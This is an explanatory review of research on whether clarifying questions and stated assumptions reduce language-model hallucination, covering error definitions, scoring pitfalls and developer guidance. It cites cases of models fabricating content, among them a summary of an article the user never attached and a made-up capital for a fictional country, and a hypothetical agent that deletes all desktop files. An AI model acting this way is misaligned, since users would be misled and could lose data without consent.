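# Whether clarification and explicit assumptions reduce hallucination in language models, and what they cannot guarantee

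## Kinds of error and how they are counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Some may occur because a request leaves something out and the model fills the gap wrongly. To address this, the model can ask for the missing information before it answers, or it can answer and state the assumption it made. Studies differ in which errors they count, and that choice heavily affects whether either remedy seems to work.

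"Who is the richest club in the championship?" is a real search query and the title of a paper on underspecified questions by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026). The query doesn't specify which championship, what "richest" means, or the date. Its dataset lists Manchester City as the correct answer, but GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered Leicester City. Manchester City play in the Premier League, the top division of English football. The Championship, with a capital C, is the division below, where Leicester City spent the 2023–24 season. The model's answer may well be sensible under a reading that the dataset does not allow.

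Such a request is underspecified because it lacks information needed to settle its meaning. A model can ask a clarifying question, such as whether the user means the English second division. It can answer under a stated assumption, for example that the championship is the second division and wealth means annual revenue. Or it can guess and name a club as if the question had only one reading. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorted the behaviour of AI research agents into the same three classes, labelled Ask, Assume and Unaware. The Unaware label is based only on what the agent wrote, so it would also cover an agent whose internal state registered the missing information but whose reasoning and answer never mentioned it.

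### Two meanings of hallucination

"Hallucination" has two common meanings, and the same sentence can be a hallucination under one but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the older meaning to machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied the word to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the emphasis moved to false statements about the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this newer meaning and refers to "plausible yet incorrect statements".

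Liu and colleagues show how definitions of hallucination can conflict, using a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character without a real address. Someone who studies summarisation would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would mark it correct.

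*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem of factuality. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris Games, that answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. Conversely, if a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination because it conflicts with the document.

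Surveys tend to keep both meanings and name each. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both separate factuality hallucination, which conflicts with the facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the material in the prompt. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) extends faithfulness to cover replies that deviate from the constraints the user intended, so misreading a question counts as hallucination. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) builds a benchmark on this idea, which it calls "intent hallucination". A reply that ignores part of the request, or responds to a part that was never there, counts even if all its facts are right.

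Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they treat as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Under their definition, each claim in a reply is true, false or unknown given these choices and the input, and the reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. They would mark a claim as unknown or ambiguous if nobody can evaluate it, such as the answer "Leicester City" to a question that doesn't specify which championship it is about.

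Unless a study defines it otherwise, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Tests usually count factual errors, a cruder category that covers any answer that is false or does not match the reference answer. The answer "Leicester City" was a factual error because it did not match the reference answer, whether or not it was false.

### Four kinds of error

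An interpretation error is a response that correctly answers one reading of the request, but not the one the user meant. In an example from Hao and colleagues, a user asked for three explorers from Spain who had sailed around the world. GPT-4o's list included Ferdinand Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. They score this as a failure to respect "from Spain". One could equally argue that "from Spain" could refer to birthplace or flag, and that the note disclosed which reading the model used. Quite a few apparent misreadings come from similar ambiguity, and a clarifying question would resolve them.

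A knowledge error is a false answer to a question that the model interpreted correctly. Liu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. The question is already complete, so clarifying its meaning would not help the model answer correctly.

Sometimes the request contains a false premise and the model accepts it. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the user places a country called Freedonia on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. A retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and comes from a Marx Brothers film, but the model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and adds a population of two million. Asking what the user meant would not have helped much, because a user who believes in Freedonia would simply confirm it, so the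 model needed to correct the premise instead.

Execution errors are errors in what a model produces or does, such as code that fails its tests, a wrong call to a software tool, or a wrong database query. In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent on a payment page is told to click "Submit". The page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent tries to click a nonexistent submit button. They class this as a hallucination because the agent's output implies something false about the page. They don't use the word for an agent that understands the page correctly but picks a bad action, or for one that ignores its goal. All of these agents fail in the same visible way. The term "execution error" therefore describes an outcome, which any of the other three kinds of error can cause.

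### Why studies disagree about missing information

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Wen and colleagues illustrate this most clearly because they measure the same answers in two ways. They tested three agents that search the web and write long reports: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Each agent received complete research questions and versions with details removed or made vaguer. For example, one version replaced the name of a specific class of drugs with "pain relievers".

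The first measure was how well a report met the needs stated in the complete question, as judged by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores fell significantly for most agents and benchmarks when the question omitted its scope or technical terms. The second was citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. For the questions with the most information removed, it rose by 0.45 percentage points for DR Tulu and fell by 2.14 points for GPT-5.4, but neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that underspecification "does not lead to more hallucination". If they had counted an answer to the wrong question as a hallucination, as Hao and colleagues do, the same reports would have supported the opposite conclusion.

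Their conclusion is also limited because they could measure citations for only two of the agents, and the check doesn't cover claims without a citation. Even a report that cites its documents faithfully can be wrong if the documents are wrong.

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-4o answer paraphrases of 369,837 queries and used a correctness score to mark answers as hallucinated. The score combines a judging model's verdict with two measures of textual overlap. Queries that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a higher risk category. A score of this type tends to penalise an answer that is right for a reading of the query other than the dataset's, so it counts interpretation errors together with knowledge errors. The two studies differ in design as well as in definition, since Watson and colleagues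 report a correlation across different queries and their model had no search tools. Neither result refutes the other, because they measure different things.

Some gaps in a request lead to answers that count as errors under almost any definition. Hao and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model replies with a summary of an article it has made up. Even if every sentence of the summary is true, the claim to have summarised the user's article is false, and the model could have prevented the error with a short question asking for the article.

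### What the user can settle and what the user cannot

These errors arise from two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about what the user means. The user can usually resolve it in a sentence, and often nobody else can, because searching will not reveal which championship they had in mind. The second is about what is true. The user usually cannot resolve this, since they asked because they did not know. Even after the championship question has been clarified to "Which club in the English second division had the highest revenue in 2023–24?", the model still needs the clubs' accounts, and its answer can still be false.

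Sometimes the user knows the missing fact about the world. A programmer who asks for help with a database, for example, may know which version the company runs. Wen and colleagues instead want agents to distinguish uncertainty that further search can resolve from information that only the user can supply.

Both kinds can justify abstention (declining to answer). *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses test questions that cover three grounds for abstaining: a false premise, an underspecified intent, and an unknown answer. A clarifying question directly addresses underspecified intent. When the answer is unknown, "I don't know" is the honest reply, but Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents fabricated content without adding to the model's knowledge.

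### Coverage and selective risk

When a model abstains on some questions, its error rate depends on whether those questions are counted. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, responds to 30 with a clarifying question, and answers the other 70, getting 21 wrong. Its error rate is 21% per question (21 of 100) and 30% per attempted answer (21 of 70). The share of questions it attempts, here 70%, is its coverage, and the error rate among attempted answers is its selective risk. Multiplying the two gives the error rate per question (0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21).

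A model that never asks for clarification might give the same 70 answers, word for word, and guess on the other 30 questions, getting 18 wrong.

| What the model does | Attempted answers | Wrong answers | Error per question | Error per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 questions | 100 | 39 | 39% | 39% |
| Asks on 30, and the test ends there | 70 | 21 | 21% | 30% |
| Asks on 30, gets replies, then answers | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

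The error rate per question falls from 39% in the first row to 21% in the second, although no answer has improved. Selective risk also falls, because the model asked for clarification on questions where its guesses were unusually bad. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage alongside selective risk, since a model can lower its selective risk simply by declining the difficult questions. The third row assumes that the user replies and the model then gets only 9 of the 30 clarified questions wrong. Total errors are then 30 instead of the original 39. This reduction is the real gain from asking, and a test that stops at the clarifying question cannot measure it.

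Raters can also mistake a request for clarification for an error. Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B) factual questions with and without a key detail. The two raters were supposed to record a bare request for more information as an abstention, but they marked many such requests as incorrect answers. A later check reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to questions without the key detail, about a third of all replies to those questions.

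The two raters' close agreement had hidden the problem, because they had made the same mistake every time on the sample they both scored. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.853. The same rules also judge a reply that commits to an answer only against the answer key, so a model that states its assumption gets the same mark for correctness as one that guesses without saying so.

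### Pass@1 and simulated users

Studies of programming use a different count, pass@1, which is the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes all the tests. A model whose first program passes every test on 31 of 50 tasks has a pass@1 of 62%. A program that fails one test out of ten counts as a failure, just like a program that does not start.

The tests also accept only one interpretation of the task. Suppose the instruction is to sort customers by name, the tests expect sorting by surname, and the program correctly sorts by first name. The program fails, and this is counted under pass@1 as an execution error, although the model misinterpreted the instruction. Asking the right clarifying question can therefore raise pass@1 without any improvement in programming skill. The score is also a poor measure of hallucination, because a program can pass even when the model's explanation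 of it is false, and can fail without containing any false statement about the world.

Someone has to answer the clarifying questions in such a test. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model, which answers from the complete task description. Oracle clarification gives the tested model the right questions and their true answers, so its skill in asking doesn't affect the result.

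A simulated user of this kind typically answers truthfully and at once, without losing patience or misremembering details such as file names. It also has a complete goal from the first turn, which may be its least realistic feature. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, and selected those in which the researcher rephrased the query after reading an answer. They compared the first and final queries in 203 pairs, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first had lacked. In 37% of those 176 pairs, the missing information was terminology, which the researcher may not have known at the start.

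Three people and one system are too few to show how common this is, and Wen and colleagues looked only at queries that someone had revised. But a person who discovers what they wanted by reading a first answer could not have told the model beforehand, however good its question, whereas a simulated user could, because its instructions already contained the full specification. It may even reveal the detail that the tests check. Results with simulated users may therefore overstate the benefit of clarification. The bias may not always run in that direction, since a real person can also volunteer something that no question asked for, while a simulated user that sticks to its script will not.

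## The case for asking before answering

The main argument for clarifying questions is that when a model needs a fact that only the user knows and that isn't in the conversation, it must either ask for it or invent it. Better training doesn't remove this choice, because no training data could record what one person meant on one occasion. A model that states its assumption is still inventing the fact, though the user can see that it did.

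*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants to know when Alan Bean landed on the moon but types "When did he land on the moon?" A model that replies with a date has assumed which astronaut the user means without saying so. The paper found that the language models of the time rarely asked for clarification, and it also mentions widespread reports of models "hallucinating" answers to unanswerable questions.

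Telling users to write complete requests probably wouldn't remove the need for clarifying questions. Tix and Binsted, in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, point to software engineering, where developers use interviews and questionnaires to question customers before starting work. They do this because customers can't be relied on to state their requirements clearly on demand.

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) make a broader case for asking. They argue that when someone types "Recommend some coffee shops" without giving a city or a preference, a direct answer is often generic or misses what the user wanted. Only some such answers are hallucinations. A list of real coffee shops in the wrong city misinterprets the request but contains no false statement, and a generic list may not be an error at all. Asking can therefore make a system's answers much more useful without making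 them more truthful.

### The standard procedure

Kuhn and colleagues set out a sequence that much later work roughly follows, in which the model detects an ambiguity, asks a clarifying question, receives an answer, and then responds. ClarifyGPT and other coding systems apply a similar sequence to programming requests.

The test for ambiguity used a prompt containing a few example questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the new question and the words "This question is ambiguous:". The score was the probability that the model assigned to "True" as the next word. If the score was low, the model answered immediately. If it was high, a line was added saying that the model had to ask a clarifying question first, and the model completed it. After the user replied, the model answered with the whole exchange in its prompt.

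They tested this on 200 pairs of trivia questions. Each pair had a complete question and a version with one detail removed, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. A second language model, given the complete question in its instructions, played the user. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

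Kuhn and colleagues also penalised needless questions. In their adjusted score, a correct answer to a complete question is worth 0.8 instead of 1 if the model asked for clarification first.

| Method | Correct answers | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything directly | 34.25% | 34.25% |
| Has an instruction to ask when a question is unclear | 37.50% | 37.50% |
| Asks about every question | 53.50% | 48.25% |
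| Asks selectively (CLAM) | 54.75% | 54.40% |

Without the penalty, selective asking beat constant asking by only 1.25 points, or five questions out of 400. Nearly all of its advantage comes from asking the user fewer clarifying questions. Telling the model to ask when a question was unclear helped little, even though the same model could identify ambiguous questions in a separate step.

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of accuracy on each half of the test. When the model asked about every question, it answered 109 of the 200 ambiguous questions and 105 of the 200 complete ones correctly. When it answered everything directly, it got 137 right in total. If it did about as well on the complete questions as before, only about 30 of those correct answers came from the ambiguous half. On that assumption, asking raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from roughly 15% to 55%, about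 the same as on complete questions. The remaining 45% were mostly questions whose answers the model didn't know, or at least couldn't retrieve.

These numbers are dated because they come from a model several generations old. The researchers also created the ambiguity themselves by deleting names. "Where in England was she born?" has no most likely reading, so a guess is very unlikely to be right and asking for clarification looks unusually effective. Other conditions were favorable too. In the researchers' own check of 100 conversations, the simulated user gave the correct clarification 98.8% of the time. The model's clarifying questions were right in 84% of cases, and the failures mostly repeated the original question or asked about something irrelevant.

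### Separating doubt about meaning from doubt about fact

If a model answers the same question differently each time, the question may be ambiguous or the model may lack the information to answer it. Only ambiguity calls for a clarifying question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to tell the two causes apart.

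A language model first writes several clarified versions of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might specify the US and another France. The model under test then answers each version several times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing. Differences between versions whose answers are each consistent come from ambiguity in the question, while variation within each version reflects uncertainty about the facts.

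The measure of variation is entropy, which is 0 when every answer agrees and 1 bit when the answers split evenly between two options. With X for the question, C for a clarification and Y for the answer, the decomposition is:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The last term is the average entropy within each clarified version, which Hou and colleagues treat as an estimate of the model's lack of knowledge. The middle term, mutual information, is the difference between the two and measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received.

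Suppose the model always names one person for the US and another for France. The pooled answers split evenly, so total entropy is 1 bit. Entropy within each version is 0, so the whole bit is doubt about meaning. Now suppose a user asks for the year of an obscure treaty, and two rewordings of the question each produce 1912 half the time and 1913 the other half. Total entropy is again 1 bit, but entropy within each version is also 1 bit, so none of it is doubt about meaning. A system that used only total entropy would treat the two cases alike and ask the second user to clarify a question that was already clear.

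Hou and colleagues tested the method with gpt-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have labeled the ambiguous questions. They report how often a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 54.9% for total entropy and 55.0% for asking the model to rate the ambiguity itself. Their measure reached 71.7% with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8% with clarifications from the dataset's human annotators. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in thinking of the possible readings. For example, one has to realize that the answer to "What is the lowest # on the FM dial" depends on the country.

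The method measures a model's uncertainty, which is only loosely related to whether its answers are wrong. A model that gives the same wrong president every time shows no uncertainty of either kind. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model being well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. They must also assume that ambiguity in the question is the only source of randomness in the true answer.

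Yang and colleagues use a signal that takes less computation: disagreement between models. They collect one answer from each of five models, group the answers by meaning, and mark the question for clarification if the entropy is at least 0.45. A four-to-one split gives 0.50 (in natural logarithms), so one disagreeing model is enough to mark the question, even though that model may just have got a fact wrong. Partly for this reason, a reasoning model also judges whether the request lacks information, and another model settles conflicts between the two signals. The system uses these steps only to build training data. The finished model, with 8 billion parameters, decides in one pass whether to ask.

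### When a question pays

The value of a clarifying question depends on two probabilities. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading of a request is the one the user meant, and let a be the probability that the model answers correctly once the request is fully specified. A model that guesses must both pick the intended reading and answer it correctly, so it succeeds with probability pa. A model that asks learns the intended reading and succeeds with probability a. Asking therefore raises the probability of success by a − pa, or a(1 − p), and the net benefit is that gain minus the burden the question places on the user.

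| p | a | Success by guessing | Success by asking | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Asking helps most when the model is likely to know the answer once the request is clear. The first two requests are equally ambiguous, but asking helps three times as much on the first because the model is three times as likely to know the answer. If the nuisance of a question is as bad as losing 0.15 of a correct answer, the model should ask on the first request and guess on the second. Even after a perfect clarification, the model is still wrong 70% of the time on the second request.

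Zhang and Choi (2023) reach the same rule in *Clarify When Necessary*, which is that a model should ask when the user's intent is unclear and the model has the knowledge to respond once it is clear. They also warn against asking when one reading is much more likely than the others. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia.

Their experiments on AmbigQA show the effect of both factors. They gave models a clarifying question and its true answer, which GPT-3.5 had generated with access to the possible readings. When they weighted every reading equally, the clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they instead drew readings according to what people usually mean, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%. The gain fell from 18.1 points to 10.0 because guessing the most likely reading was right more often.

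The gain also shrank for three of the four Llama 2 models they tested, but it grew slightly, from 12.8 points to 14.0, for the smallest base model (7 billion parameters). The formula allows for this. That model was much better at answering common readings than rare ones (45.4% against 27.3% after clarification), so a higher a made up for a higher p. But some values of a and p will always fit a pair of scores, so these results illustrate the formula more than they test it.

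The calculation counts a wrong reading as an error, which is too harsh if two readings share an answer or the user would have accepted either. It also assumes that a model can use a clarification as well as it can use a complete request. In Zhang and Choi's translation task, the model had to rank the correct French translation of an ambiguous English sentence above an incorrect one. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50.0% to 85.8%, but all four Llama 2 models fell below 50%, to between 40.9% and 46.6%, even though the clarification was correct.

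Finally, the user has to reply truthfully. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested this with crowd workers searching for a product. Each worker read the description of a randomly chosen item, then answered questions about it from memory with "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". In the version where the system acted on their replies, 78.3% of the answers were correct, 9.5% were "Not Sure" and 12.2% contradicted the description.

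If those rates apply to the first row of the table, and the model guesses after a "Not Sure" and fails after a wrong reply, asking succeeds with probability 0.9 × (0.783 + 0.095 × 0.6), or about 0.76. The gain from asking drops from 0.36 to 0.22. Once p exceeds about 0.87, asking succeeds less often than guessing, because the user's reply is less reliable than the model's first assumption.

People probably know what they want better than they know the details of a product assigned to them. Crowd workers in a similar study, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), answered correctly 95% of the time. The assumption that users reply truthfully is therefore plausible, but it is least safe for the requests where asking would help little anyway.

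### The burden on users

Evidence from real users is more favorable to clarifying questions than one might expect, given the usual objection that people come to a model for answers and find questions tiresome. Most of that evidence, however, comes from study participants.

In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, people answered an average of 11.4 questions per product (median 7) when the system always received the correct answer regardless of what they typed, and 21 (median 14) when it used their own, sometimes mistaken, replies. In the first group, 77% stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired, and about half said afterwards that they would accept 6 to 10 questions. When the system used people's own replies, only 38% stopped because they had found the product, while 34% stopped because they were tired and 22% because the questions seemed irrelevant. The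 21 crowd workers in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* answered an average of 15 questions per item, and 71.4% said they would accept between 10 and 20.

These figures are a poor guide to how many questions a chatbot can ask. Most of the questions took a few seconds and a click, and answering them was the whole task. Someone who wants to know which club is the richest is unlikely to answer eleven questions first.

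Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, comes closer to ordinary use. She had 65 people request a short document, such as a letter or an email, and answer three open questions about it. The system used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro. Of the participants surveyed, 59% disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 84% said they would answer such questions if doing so led to better results. Users abandoned 14 of the 89 prompts they entered, and the percentages exclude people who quit, who presumably included anyone who found the questions unbearable.

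The documents themselves improved only modestly. Users preferred the version that drew on their answers in 41 cases and the version without them in 25, with 5 undecided. After some users had refined their documents with further instructions, the preference was 18 to 13 and no longer statistically significant. So a user who can correct a first draft may get much of the benefit without answering questions first. In the earlier pilot by Tix and Binsted, which had eight participants and used GPT-3.5, about half preferred the document written without questions. Participants saw no point in questions about their name or organisation, since the model could leave a blank for them to fill in later instead of inventing those details.

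Defenders of asking reply that a model should ask selectively. In the CLAM experiment, the scores suggest that the selective model asked a needless clarifying question before only 7 of its correct answers to complete questions, compared with 105 when the model always asked. Zhang and Choi let a system ask about only 10% of inputs. They chose those inputs by simulating several exchanges with the user and measuring how widely the intended meanings varied, which doubled the gain over choosing at random. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that general-purpose models used 3.9 to 5.1 turns per task on clarification, while a small model trained to ask informative questions used 1.3. The small model still completed fewer than one in five of the retail and airline tasks.

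A strict limit on questions can also cause problems, because the first question may not draw out useful information. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, 61.8% of exchanges yielded no usable information when a GPT model could ask only one question. The share fell to 18.9% with three questions. All the models recovered more of the missing content with two questions than with one, but some gained nothing from a third.

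Search logs show how people behave outside experiments. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found that users mostly clicked on a search engine's clarifying questions when the query had many plausible meanings, as the formula would predict, or when they had assumed one meaning and noticed the ambiguity only after searching. Coding agents already ask fairly often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that its agent Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Such counts don't show whether users welcomed the questions.

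Asking has a less obvious drawback that appears after the user has replied. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and rated the questions as useful (7.7 and 8.0 out of 10) and not much effort. The researchers assembled the system's answers from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and planted a mistake in two out of every three. For example, one answer respected the user's wish to install the lock personally but gave a delivery time of two weeks when the instructions required installation within one.

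People who had answered clarifying questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, while people who had not spent 81 seconds. The first group accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, and the second accepted 39%. The first group accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange made people feel those parts were settled, though a simpler explanation is that the answer visibly matched their stated preference.

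If those acceptance rates held generally, asking would have to cut wrong answers by at least a quarter to keep users from accepting more of them. In the first row of the table, errors fall by much more than that, from 46% to 10%. In the second row, where the model knows little, they fall only from 82% to 70%. Users would then accept a wrong answer in about 36% of cases instead of 32%, even though clarification had made the model slightly more accurate.

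The rates may not carry over to false statements about the world, because the planted mistakes broke requirements that participants could see on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. If people already miss nearly all factual errors, clarifying questions can't make them much less likely to catch one. Zheng and colleagues propose that systems run extra checks on the parts of an answer that the clarifying questions covered, where users were least likely to catch a mistake.

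## The case for answering under stated assumptions

When a request leaves out something the model needs, the model can answer immediately and state what it assumed. If the assumption is right, the user has the answer without first replying to a question, and if it is wrong, the user can see and correct it. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, describe this as one of two simple ways to resolve an ambiguous prompt, the other being to ask.

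In their example, a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. A model that guesses silently gives the flight time between the Italian and French cities. A model that seeks clarification would ask which cities the user means and how they plan to travel. A model that states its assumptions would reply that the *flying* time between Venice, *Italy* and Paris, *France* is 1 hour and 50 minutes. Those three extra words let the user spot the misunderstanding and rephrase.

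Stating assumptions also suits people who don't yet know exactly what they want, such as the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study who added terminology only after reading a first answer.

Stoica and colleagues argue for their position without reporting an experiment. They also suspect that models may need extra training to state their assumptions this way.

### What a stated assumption changes

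Stating an assumption can turn a false statement into a true one without changing the answer. Suppose the user who asked for the richest club in the championship meant the Premier League, and the model names Leicester City. That answer is false, but "If you mean the English second division, the richest club is Leicester City" may be true, because it is only about the second division. The user still lacks the answer they wanted, but they haven't been misled.

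If another second-division club was richer, the conditional statement is false, whichever competition the user had in mind, because people read it as a claim about which second-division club is richest. By contrast, classical logic treats "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false, so every answer that stated the wrong assumption would be true, including "If you mean the English second division, the richest club is Real Madrid".

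A stated assumption can therefore disclose an interpretation error, but it leaves a knowledge error as it was.

Stoica and colleagues similarly distinguish describing what a task should do from describing how to check the result. Stated assumptions help with the first. To illustrate the second, they show a model naming the SSC Tuatara as the fastest road car, when the Koenigsegg Jesko Absolut is faster, and a model saying the Toyota Tacoma TRD Pro has 16-inch wheels, when it has 18-inch ones. Neither mistake comes from misunderstanding the question, and a user who knew enough to notice it would probably not have needed to ask.

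Tests with scoring rules like those of Sadi and colleagues can't detect the benefit of stating an assumption, because an answer gets the same mark whether or not it states one.

### Answers with conditions attached

Some question-answering tests give credit for conditions. *Chain of Condition* (2024) uses two of them. For some of ConditionalQA's 3,427 questions, a complete answer must include any condition the question leaves open. If someone asked whether they could claim a benefit, for instance, a complete answer might be "yes, if you live in England". In ShARC, an older dataset, questions may leave out relevant facts, but the system has to ask follow-up questions instead until it can answer yes or no.

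In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to ambiguous questions. They define a condition as a contextual constraint or assumption that resolves an ambiguity. For each of 200 questions, they used passages retrieved from Wikipedia to identify the possible interpretations and wrote an answer for each one. Every system tested received the same passages, so differences in search could not affect the results.

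Models that considered the conditions before answering performed 20% better, and supplying the conditions explicitly added another 5%. This suggests that models can work out most of the useful conditions themselves when given the relevant passages. That is encouraging, because Hou and colleagues found that much of the difficulty lay in thinking of the possible readings. The passages probably help a lot with this, since an article that lists several competitions called "the championship" makes the ambiguity easy to notice.

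The 20% figure is weaker evidence about false statements. Li and colleagues use metrics that take conditions into account, so a model may score higher for covering more readings as well as for getting more facts right. Models also had to consider the conditions before they answered, and that step might improve an answer even if the user never saw the conditions. The models date from early 2025 at the latest.

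### When stating an assumption beats asking

The previous section compared guessing silently with asking a clarifying question. Stating an assumption is a third option, and its value depends on how often users catch a wrong one. As before, p is the probability that the most likely reading is the intended one, and a is the probability of a correct answer once the request is clear. Let d be the probability that a user notices and corrects a wrong assumption.

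A silent guess succeeds with probability pa. Stating the assumption adds the cases in which the likeliest reading is wrong (probability 1 − p), the user notices, and the model knows the answer to the corrected question. So:

success = pa + (1 − p)da = a[p + (1 − p)d]

Answering under stated assumptions gives the same results as guessing silently if users never notice wrong assumptions. If they always notice, they get as many correct answers as if the model had asked, and they only have to reply when the assumption was wrong.

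The table uses the same three requests as before. We assume that users catch 80% of wrong assumptions, and that each reply they write, whether to answer a question or correct an assumption, is as bad as losing 0.15 of a correct answer.

| p | a | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.75 |

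Stating the assumption is the best option for all three requests, but for the first, asking would be better if users caught fewer than 70% of wrong assumptions. For the other two, the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefits, so stating the assumption is better no matter how few wrong assumptions users catch.

The calculation leaves out any harm done before the user can correct the model. A flight time for the wrong Venice wastes only a few seconds, but an agent that acts on a wrong assumption may do something irreversible, and having stated the assumption then helps little.

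### Developers' guidance

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both largely let the model judge whether to ask or assume. OpenAI calls its document, the Model Spec, a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. It presents the Model Spec as a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

The Spec has recommended both techniques together since at least early 2025. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists one of the Spec's rules as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The rule was a guideline, which is now the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority. A company that builds a product on the model could presumably tell it never to ask questions.

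For agents, the advice leans towards asking when a mistake would be serious. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI had added related principles a month earlier, which say that agents should stay within a scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible approaches, and disclose irreversible actions.

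OpenAI revised the Spec again on August 18, 2026. Its summary of the changes includes clearer guidance on false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The summary lists no change to the advice on assumptions, but it does include small edits and the removal of guidance written for older models, so the wording of that advice may have changed.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* puts more weight on inferring what the user means. It says that Claude, the company's model, should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for better flow in their essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should also respect preferences users wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping the code in the same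 programming language.

Anthropic also warns against making too many assumptions about what users "really" want, and tells Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". But it lists unnecessary clarifying questions on simple agentic tasks among the behaviours that make Claude more annoying and less useful. The same list includes unnecessary caveats, so it could discourage stated assumptions too, since "assuming you mean the second division" is an unnecessary caveat if the user obviously meant that one.

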